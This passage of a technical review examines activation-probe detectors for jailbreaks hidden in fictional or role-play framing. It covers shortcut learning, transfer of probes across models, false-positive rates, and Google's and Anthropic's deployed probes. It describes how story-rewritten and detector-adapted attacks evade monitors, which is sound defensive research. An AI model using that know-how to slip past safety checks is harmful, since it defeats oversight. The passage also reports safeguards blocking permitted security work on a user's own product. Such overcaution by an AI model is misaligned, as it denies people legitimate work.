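Information about the dataset and information about harm seem to overlap. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, average accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effect varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one set of hidden instructions and a loss of 34 on another. A method that removes framing, as ReDAct tries to do, could therefore also remove some of the evidence of harm.

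Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for individual shortcuts, and counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight in the probe fell by half or more when some dataset was left out. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. Deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop. Seven attempted remedies, such as reweighting the examples, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

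A probe may fail on a left-out dataset because it relied on shortcuts, or because its training data lacked that kind of attack, such as attempts to extract a password. Leaving out a dataset removes both its style and its subject, so the test can't separate these causes. For concealed jailbreaks, a more informative test would leave out a framing while keeping the goals the same.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

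In *Prompted to Discriminate*, Elad David and Max Fomin of the security company Zenity tried to make the activations more useful. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and trained a probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the added text so that it doesn't affect the answer.

They tested this on three models with 13 datasets, again leaving out one dataset at a time. They also compared the instruction with other added texts of about the same length to find out which part of it helped. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, relative to a probe with no added text.

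| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model to classify the prompt improved detection by up to about 4 points, and the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". On Gemma, even asking about length helped as much. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the request made the model judge harm. Any request to classify may make many properties of the input easier to read, or models may tend to assess safety whenever someone asks them to classify something. David and Fomin say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and suggest repeating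 the test with a property unrelated to safety.

The real labels did matter when the probe had to avoid false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe on Llama caught an average of 31% of harmful prompts with no added text, 51% with the real labels and 22% with A and B. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 18%, 43% and 11%. Gemma also did better with the real labels, though by less, and Qwen showed almost no difference. David and Fomin are cautious about the size of these gains because results at such a strict threshold vary a lot.

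The researchers argue that the success of A and B rules out one of the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found, since those labels contain no alarming words. This argument is weak because the added text is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so its vocabulary could not distinguish them. The probe could still rely on alarming words in the user's own message. The researchers do not claim that their probe detects harm itself. They also compared each harmful dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts, so the WildJailbreak result doesn't show that the probe can separate harmful role-play from harmless role-play.

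### A probe that separates harmless prompts

A probe that responds only to harm should not be able to tell two sets of harmless prompts apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran this check in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of several defences used together. They trained one probe on an early layer of Vicuna-7B and another on a middle layer.

| Test | Early layer, AUROC | Middle layer, AUROC |
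|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless datasets | 0.866 | 0.792 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the early-layer probe as largely a topic detector because it separated the harmless datasets from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The middle-layer probe did detect harm in plain prompts, scoring 0.933 on JailbreakBench. That result is more convincing than a score on AdvBench and Alpaca would be, because JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with similar harmless ones. But this probe also separated the harmless datasets well above chance, so a probe can evidently respond to both harm and the source of a prompt.

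That mixture makes thresholds unreliable. When the middle-layer probe was set to flag about 1% of a general set of instructions, it flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. It caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. Prompts adapted to the detector evaded it completely.

### Do jailbreaks share a common sign?

A detector could also look for signs that a jailbreak is working, whatever its goal. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether different attacks share such signs. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed against five models.

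When the test included attacks the probes had been trained on, the best probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three of them. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Probes transferred better only on Ministral-8B, a model without safety fine-tuning.

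Every prompt in this experiment had a harmful goal, so these probes could not have learned to separate harmful goals from harmless ones. Their poor transfer is evidence that attacks succeed in different ways, which fits Chua and colleagues' finding that persona prompts, rewording and code leave different patterns in the harmfulness and refusal signals. Methods such as JBShield that also rely on a direction for the jailbreak itself may therefore transfer poorly too. The result is less relevant to a detector that looks only for the harmful goal.

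Kirch and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes, which had the same difficulty with unfamiliar attacks. A more flexible classifier doesn't make up for training data that lack the relevant variety.

### Controls for a goal-and-framing detector

These failures suggest four controls for any detector meant to separate a prompt's goal from its framing.

The test set should pair every goal with every framing, so that framing alone gives no clue to the label. Researchers should report the share flagged for each of the four kinds of prompt. They could also use Alotaibi and Ahmed's check, comparing the detector's scores for harmless film scripts with those for harmless plain requests. An AUROC far from 0.5 would mean the framing still affects the score.

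But crossing doesn't remove the vocabulary of the goal. "Cheat" may appear in every harmful film-script prompt and "protect" in every harmless one. A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same prompts as the detector, would show how much of the detector's performance such words could explain. The comparison is most useful when both goals need the same words. For example, one prompt might request a film scene showing how a student cheats in an online exam without being noticed, and another a scene showing how a teacher notices a student cheating in an online exam. If the text-only classifier does as well as the detector, there is no evidence that the activations add anything.

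The test should also include framings that were not used to develop the detector. To test film scripts, researchers would leave all of them, harmful and harmless, out of every stage of development, including the choice of layer and threshold. For FrameShield, that would mean retraining ReDAct as well as changing the reference set. A random split of GoalFrameBench is too easy, because variations of the same prompt would appear in both the training and test sets. Leaving out similar framings together, such as film scripts and stage plays, would be stricter, as the drop on AdvBench and HarmBench suggests. The goals should stay the same, so that any loss of accuracy comes from the new framing.

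The framings should also come from several writers, because a detector trained on GoalFrameBench may have learned GPT-4.1's writing habits. People and several models should each write equal numbers of harmful and harmless versions, so that recognising the writer gives no clue to the label. Researchers can then train the detector on all but one writer, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each writer. If accuracy drops sharply whenever the writer is new, the detector has learned how particular writers disguise a goal and will probably miss the same disguise from another writer.

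## Do the detectors carry over to other models and new kinds of goal?

The claim that a detector works across model families can mean three things. It can mean that researchers can fit a good detector to each model using the same method, that a detector fitted to one model works on another without new labelled examples, or that a detector's threshold keeps its false-positive rate when the model or the prompts change.

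Farzam and colleagues call FrameShield "model-agnostic", but they refitted it for each of the eight models they tested, training a new ReDAct and building a new benign reference set each time. They never applied one model's detector to another. Most of the evidence on other detectors also comes from refitting, including the results for JBShield, MTK and the tensor method that Kadali and Papalexakis fitted to base models, chat models and models with refusal removed.

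Azov and colleagues tested how much of their detector, SALLIE, needs refitting for each model. SALLIE always compares a prompt with reference activations from the same model, but its other settings (the layers, the number of neighbours and the threshold) could be shared across models. They first used one shared set of settings for text, chosen using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, then adjusted only the threshold for each model, and finally refitted all the settings for each model. The table gives F1 on text.

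| Model | Shared settings | New threshold only | All settings refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |

Gemma-4 was not used to choose the shared settings, so its rise from 0.62 to 0.79 suggests that layers and neighbour counts can carry over even when the threshold does not. SmolVLM2 is a counterexample, because with the shared layers, no threshold kept false positives within the 0.1% limit on the validation data.

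### FrameShield on goals left out of calibration

Farzam and colleagues tested whether FrameShield generalises to new goals by dividing GoalFrameBench by goal category, such as fraud or misinformation. They built the benign reference set from some categories and tested FrameShield on the others. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1.

| Model | Last, familiar goals | Last, new goals | Crit, familiar goals | Crit, new goals |
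|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
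| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.72 |

FrameShield-Last's average accuracy barely changes (0.73 to 0.72), while FrameShield-Crit's falls from 0.81 to 0.74. FrameShield-Crit loses 29 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 22 on Vicuna-13B, but gains 7 on Llama-3-8B. Farzam and colleagues describe the gap as relatively small in most cases, which is fair for FrameShield-Last but less so for FrameShield-Crit.

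These accuracies are hard to compare because the share of jailbreaks in the tests seems to have changed. For an accuracy of *A* and an F1 of *F*, the jailbreaks that a detector catches make up this share of all the test prompts:

share = *F*(1 − *A*) / (2(1 − *F*))

Jailbreaks must make up at least this share of the test, and at most this share plus the error rate, 1 − *A*. For FrameShield-Last on Llama-2-7B with new goals, the minimum is 0.81 × 0.31 / 0.38, or 66%. For FrameShield-Crit on Llama-3-8B, the maximum is 19% + 17%, or 36%. If each version was tested on the same mix for all eight models, jailbreaks made up about two thirds of the new-goal test for FrameShield-Last and about one third for FrameShield-Crit. They made up about half of the main test.

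If a third of the prompts are jailbreaks, a detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 0.67. FrameShield-Crit scored lower than that on Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-13B. The next table gives the error rates these mixes imply for FrameShield-Crit. Rounding and uncertainty about the mix could shift most of them by several points.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught, familiar → new goals | Benign prompts flagged, familiar → new goals |
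|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% → 57% | 1% → 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 75% → 82% | 15% → 33% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71% → 72% | 9% → 27% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87% → 92% | 25% → 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% → 57% | 1% → 4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 48% → 51% | 0% → 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% → 93% | 3% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79% → 96% | 2% → 36% |

On this reading, FrameShield-Crit still catches jailbreaks with new goals, but on five models it flags many more benign prompts. Its accuracy rises on Llama-3-8B mostly because the test contains more benign prompts, which it rarely flags on that model. For FrameShield-Last, the same calculation gives changes of at most about 12 points in the share of jailbreaks caught or benign prompts flagged, though that version already flagged most benign prompts on three models.

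The rise in false alarms counts against the claim that the detectors generalise automatically. If the framing part carried only framing, a benign prompt in a familiar framing would score the same whatever its goal. Benign prompts from new categories may look unusual because the framing part also carries information about the goal. But GPT-4.1 may also have written somewhat different stories for different categories, and leaving categories out may have shrunk the reference set, which makes false alarms more likely.

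The test also has weaknesses that could make FrameShield look better than it is. Farzam and colleagues describe leaving categories out of the reference set but not out of ReDAct's training data, so ReDAct had probably trained on the goals that were meant to be new. The scores for familiar goals are identical to those in the main test for all eight models and both versions, so they probably come from that test rather than from a matching split. Without JBShield's results on the same split, we can't tell whether relying on framing helps with new goals.

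### A kind of harm that text detectors miss

Detectors that look for harm in the goal also depend on which harms their training data include. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *False Sense of Security*) studied instructions to household robots, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. They call such instructions "physical jailbreaks", although the wording hides nothing and the danger comes from the physical result.

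A detector that compares activations with examples of harmful text caught only 10% to 19% of these instructions on Qwen2.5 models. To see why, the researchers trained one probe to separate safe instructions from openly harmful ones, and another to separate safe instructions from physically dangerous ones. The angle between the two probes' weights was 72 to 76 degrees in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Probes trained on different examples differ anyway, so the researchers also trained probes on random splits of the unsafe instructions. On the 3-billion-parameter model, these differed by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 76 degrees for the original two probes.

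The paper's own probe, PRISM, was trained on both kinds of harm. After refitting, it was 86% to 88% accurate on four sizes of Qwen2.5, with false-positive rates of 12% to 14%. In a stricter test, the danger depended on the combination of an object and a place, so neither alone was enough to identify it. A word-based classifier scored at chance on this test, while PRISM reached an AUROC of 0.72. The activations therefore contain some information about physical danger, but a detector trained on harmful text uses little of it.

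### Why results differ between models

Farzam and colleagues mention several possible causes of FrameShield's uneven results, but they did not run experiments that isolate any of them.

One factor is the choice of layer, which evidently matters because the large increases in false alarms occur in FrameShield-Crit and not in FrameShield-Last. The selection may favour layers with more leakage, but the paper does not compare leakage at the two layers.

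Researchers also can't assume that the best layer sits at the same relative depth in every model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict one model's activations from another's for 42 pairs of models. Each layer of the target model was predicted from a band of layers in the source model. Using only a single source layer for each target layer made the match worse on every retrieval measure.

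Poor training may also explain why choosing a critical layer did not help on Mistral and Llama-3. Farzam and colleagues observed that ReDAct had trouble converging on some layers of these models, and they think this is the reason. They don't report retraining or excluding those layers. FrameShield-Crit's scores for the two models are also identical in every column, which might be a coincidence or a reporting error.

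The size of the vectors may matter too. Farzam and colleagues say that the length of the framing vector had little effect on how well ReDAct separated the factors but a noticeable effect on detection, because anomalies are harder to find in more dimensions, though they give no figures. False alarms on new goals rose by about 18 points on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, but by about 3 on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The width of the models' own activations can't explain this difference, since all four use 4,096 numbers per activation.

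The role of safety training is mostly conjecture. Azov and colleagues suggest that it may affect how clearly a model separates malicious from benign inputs, but they note that their models also differ in size, architecture and training data. *AISA* (2026) avoids most of this problem by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 with different amounts of safety training. It trained classifiers on individual attention heads in these versions, and the classifiers' weights had cosine similarities above 0.265. That is clearly more than chance for vectors of this size, but it allows angles of up to 75 degrees, so it is weak support for the paper's claim that the versions share one representation of safety. The most informative heads moved to later layers only in the strongly safety-trained models.

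### Moving a fitted probe to another model

A company that releases a new model every few months would prefer to keep its existing probe. Tsatsos tested whether probes still work on later models by applying probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on text written by a stronger reasoning model.

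The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUROC on the XSTest benchmark changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. One reason is that a moderate rotation has little effect on how a probe ranks prompts. If the classes form two equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle *θ* keeps cos *θ* of the separation between them, measured in standard deviations. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89 for clouds 2 standard deviations apart. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than their angles predict.

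Detectors are harder to move between models trained separately. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have equally wide activations and the same number of layers, yet Bakker and Louizos (2026) found in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that probes moved directly between them performed at chance. Each model has its own coordinates. Suppose model B represents everything as model A does, but turned by 90 degrees. A prompt at (1, 0) in A is then at (0, 1) in B. A probe with weights (1, 0) scores the prompt 1 in A and 0 in B, even though both models hold the same information.

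Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem by describing each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't change those angles, so a probe trained on them can be applied to any model that has processed the same anchors. Their safety probes predicted whether a model's answer was unsafe, using activations from the answer and labels from Llama Guard 3.

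Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, rotate the probe instead. They run 600 neutral sentences through both models and find the rotation *R* that minimises

‖*R a*₁ − *b*₁‖² + … + ‖*R a*₆₀₀ − *b*₆₀₀‖²

where *a* and *b* are the two models' activations for the same sentence, after subtracting each model's average. The new probe has weights *R w*. In the example above, the rotation turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the prompt scores 1 again. Neither method needs labelled examples from the new model.

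| Transfer | Test | Probe trained on the new model, AUROC | Transferred probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos: unchanged, base to distilled | XSTest | 0.88–0.96 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Alpman and Altun: rotated, between six models | XSTest | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Bakker and Louizos: anchors, between six models | BeaverTails answers | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Bakker and Louizos: anchors, between six models | Toxic-chat answers | 0.88 | 0.84 |

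The anchor method did worse on some models from families outside the original six. On BeaverTails, the AUROC was 0.79 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. These estimates are unstable because at most 5% of those models' answers were unsafe. A test on mathematics gives clearer evidence of failure. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B predicted whether its solution would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.79, which shows that its activations contain the relevant information, but transferred probes scored only 0.52.

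Other work has moved probes between models, but for properties unrelated to jailbreaks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used linear maps to move probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports an earlier success with small models of one family, from 70 to 160 million parameters.

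None of these studies moved a detector for concealed jailbreaks between models, and FrameShield could be an especially hard case. Alpman and Altun found that high-variance directions in the activations match much better across models than low-variance ones. FrameShield uses the low-variance axes of the framing part and magnifies small deviations along them, so it might also magnify errors in the mapping between models. A map more flexible than a rotation may not help. In Alpman and Altun's tests, such maps matched the neutral sentences more closely, but the transferred probes did worse. The maps shrank directions that matter little for neutral text, some of which carried the signal the probes needed.

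### Thresholds carry over less well than rankings

Alpman and Altun also set a transferred probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset. At that threshold, it flagged 31% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A probe trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the increase came from the change of prompts rather than the change of model. When they set the threshold on harmless XSTest prompts instead, the false-positive rate was close to 5% on other harmless prompts from that set. The transferred probe then caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, and the probe trained on the new model caught 86%.

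A threshold chosen for one model can also work poorly on another. In Tsatsos's experiment, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. Their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042, so a developer who checked only the AUROC after such an update would miss the extra false alarms.

### Which models researchers have tested

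Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-4B, can reason before it answers, but they report no test of the detector with reasoning switched on. Other researchers have probed larger models for harmful requests, including the 72-billion-parameter model in *False Sense of Security*. Tsatsos's distilled reasoning models had up to 32 billion parameters. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one and reached an AUROC of 0.95, but the probe predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, not harm.

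Outsiders can't run any of these detectors on a closed model because they don't have access to its activations. Azov and colleagues suggest checking prompts with an open model before sending them to the closed one, though they have not tested this. The check would depend on how the open model represents a prompt, and one model's activations may reflect a disguised goal that the other's do not.

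## What would it take to use such a detector on a deployed model?

A company that runs its own model can read the activations. The harder problem is false positives, because nearly all of its users are innocent. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak and a detector catches 90% of them. In a million prompts, it would catch 90 of the 100 jailbreaks. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also flag about 50,000 innocent prompts, so only about 1 flag in 550 would be correct. Even at 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 innocent prompts, and about 1 flag in 12 would be correct.

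If jailbreaks make up a share *π* of prompts, and the detector catches a share *R* of them and flags a share *F* of the innocent prompts, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

When *π* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *F*. In the first example, catching every jailbreak would only raise precision from 1 in 550 to 1 in 500, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 1 in 57. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 11,000 innocent prompts.

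The useful measure of such a detector is its recall at a very low false-positive rate. Accuracy is misleading because a detector that never flags anything would score 99.99% on this traffic.

### Which detectors report it

FrameShield sets its threshold for a target false-positive rate of 5%, and Farzam and colleagues report only accuracy and F1. A lower target would require a higher threshold, which would reduce recall somewhat. In the earlier example with three axes, the threshold was 5.99 and FrameShield flagged a prompt that scored 8. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold would be 13.8 and FrameShield would not flag that prompt.

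Some of the other detectors have better figures. David and Fomin measured their probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and Feng and colleagues did the same for their guard model with the Mahalanobis distance. MTK, which ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer, has results at three false-positive rates, but only for GCG's nonsense strings. The last column again assumes that 1 prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak.

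| False-positive rate | Jailbreaks caught by MTK | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 1 in 540 |
| 1% | 74% | 1 in 140 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 1 in 54 |

The last row is very uncertain because the MTK tests used 500 innocent prompts for each attack, and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt. Even if a detector flags none of *n* innocent prompts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 innocent prompts with no false alarms.

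The harmless prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble the service's own traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts can block far more of another.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms fall mostly on people whose honest requests look like jailbreaks. One of the jailbreaks that Farzam and colleagues started from casts the model as a white-hat hacker hired to test a company's network, and another is presented as strictly educational. A security tester or a teacher could truthfully write the same thing.

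Few researchers separately measure how often a detector flags harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. In CT0's own evaluation, the screening component flagged 6.7% of such prompts at the stricter of two thresholds. At that rate, a novelist who sent 20 of them in a day would get at least one flag on average.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one kind of request. Suppose fiction makes up 1% of innocent traffic, and a detector flags 6.7% of it but only 0.05% of everything else. The overall rate is about 0.12%, which sounds acceptable, but the detector flags innocent fiction more than 100 times as often as other innocent traffic.

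People doing security work already complain that safeguards block it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant submitting an identity document and waiting several business days.

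KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that this is one engineer's experience, and that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns. The engineer finished the job with an open-weight model. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) reports that commercial models can refuse to analyse a vulnerability even when the researcher has the product owner's permission.

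These complaints concern a sensitive subject more than an elaborate framing, and anecdotes can't establish an error rate. But they illustrate how a wrongly blocked professional may move to a model with weaker safeguards, a risk that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the experiments behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes take as input the activations of every token at a layer halfway through the model.

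How a probe combines its token scores strongly affects whether it catches a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 10 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and those tokens score 5 while the others score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages would let the prompt through. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here is 5. On very long prompts that combined an attack request with large amounts of code, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, and the preferred probe missed 3%.

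The researchers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which flagging ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missing attacks. They also tested harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. They did not use these questions to choose the threshold, and in the overall test score an error on them counted one twenty-fifth as much as an error on ordinary prompts. They consider it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally.

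| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Same probe, using the highest single tokens | 0.5% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

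The last column shows the test closest to concealed jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a narrative, and an automated judge checked that the answers were still harmful. The preferred probe missed these attacks about five times as often as plain ones. The test included no harmless stories, so we can't tell how often the probes would flag those by mistake.

There are few security questions (the percentages are consistent with a set of 149 prompts), so differences of a few points between classifiers could easily be chance.

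In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment but weighted missed attacks a fifth as heavily. The preferred design then flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 2.0% of security questions, but it missed 17% of plain attacks and 70% of those rewritten as stories. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a plain attack, the share of flags that are correct would rise from about 1 in 78 to 1 in 26.

The researchers also combined the preferred probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and Flash decides the rest. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. It cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap. The paper reports that Google has deployed probes, but not that it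 has deployed this combination.

### Anthropic's two-stage check

Because jailbreaks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly innocent prompts, but a second check can filter out most of these false alarms. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of jailbreaks and flags 5% of innocent prompts. The second stage checks only the flagged prompts, catching 95% of the jailbreaks among them and flagging 1% of the innocent ones. Out of a million prompts with 100 jailbreaks, the first stage passes on 95 jailbreaks and about 50,000 innocent prompts. The second stage flags about 90 of those jailbreaks and 500 of the innocent prompts. About 1 in 7 flags is then correct, compared with about 1 in 530 after the first stage.

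The 1% has to hold for prompts that the first stage has already flagged. If both stages tend to flag film scripts, the second will clear far fewer of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for its Claude models. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it checks the answer as well as the prompt. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes, averaging over recent tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, trained as a classifier, reads the text. The final score combines both:

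*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(text classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cut-off of 0, the exchange would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which records what the system would flag without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. That 0.05% includes any correct refusals. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of harmful exchanges, about 18% of its refusals would be correct. A shadow deployment can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

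The researchers compared four versions of the system:

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate text classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

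The probe mainly saved compute. In the version with two text classifiers, the first used about 77% of the compute and escalated about 10% of traffic. The probe that replaced it uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, so the second classifier, which used the other 23%, runs about 0.55 times as often. This reduces the system's relative compute from 27.8% to about 3.5% (27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55). Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model itself.

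Adding the probe did not reduce refusals, which were slightly lower with two text classifiers and no probe. The paper emphasises the drop from 0.38%, the original 2025 system's refusal rate, but Anthropic's later implementation of that design had a rate of only 0.073%. The measurements also cover different periods, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic.

People whom Anthropic invited to attack the final system found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the version with two text classifiers. With so few failures, we can't tell which system is more robust. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but they give no figures.

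The refusal rate is low partly because the subject is narrow. Most conversations have nothing to do with these weapons, so a detector can easily rule them out. A general detector for concealed jailbreaks would have to classify stories and role-play on every subject that the model refuses.

FrameShield's target of flagging 5% of innocent prompts would suit a first stage, since Anthropic's probe escalates a similar share of traffic. A first stage also needs high recall, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. Judging from its published scores, FrameShield-Crit catches about 53% of jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B. If a second stage caught 95% of the jailbreaks it received, the two stages together would catch about half of all jailbreaks.

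Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cybersecurity. Its later model Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers that block dangerous uses in this area, and Anthropic published a list of the harms they are and are not meant to prevent. Anthropic describes these classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model, which could mean text classifiers, probes or both.

### Reading the text instead

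The main alternative is to have a language model read the prompt, but how well this works depends on the model. Llama Guard 3 caught far fewer persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2 than Latent Guard did, while GPT-4.1-Mini clearly outperformed SALLIE, which compares activations with those of known attacks.

In the Gemini experiments, Flash missed half as many story attacks as the preferred probe but flagged twice as many security questions. The same probe had almost the same error rates as Flash when it used the highest single-token scores, so the difference may come mostly from how readily each classifier flags a prompt rather than from text being better for detecting disguised goals.

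A text-based check can also ask a model to state what the user really wants, then judge that statement instead of the prompt. For the two film scripts, accurate statements would be "a guide to cheating in online exams" and "advice on preventing piracy". Unlike FrameShield, this approach keeps the goal and discards the framing, and it would not flag the innocent scriptwriter's request. It fails if the model accepts the cover story and answers that the user wants a film scene.

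Rewording the classification prompt may help less than hoped. The Gemini researchers wrote eight alternatives to their prompt, some with extra instructions to correct observed mistakes. None had both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than the original. They did not specifically test asking for the user's intention first.

The clearest advantage of using activations is that it takes little extra compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In earlier work, Anthropic found that a classifier that reused the model's activations and added one layer's worth of compute slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% more compute. Anthropic cautioned that attackers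 had not yet had a chance to adapt to the new classifier.

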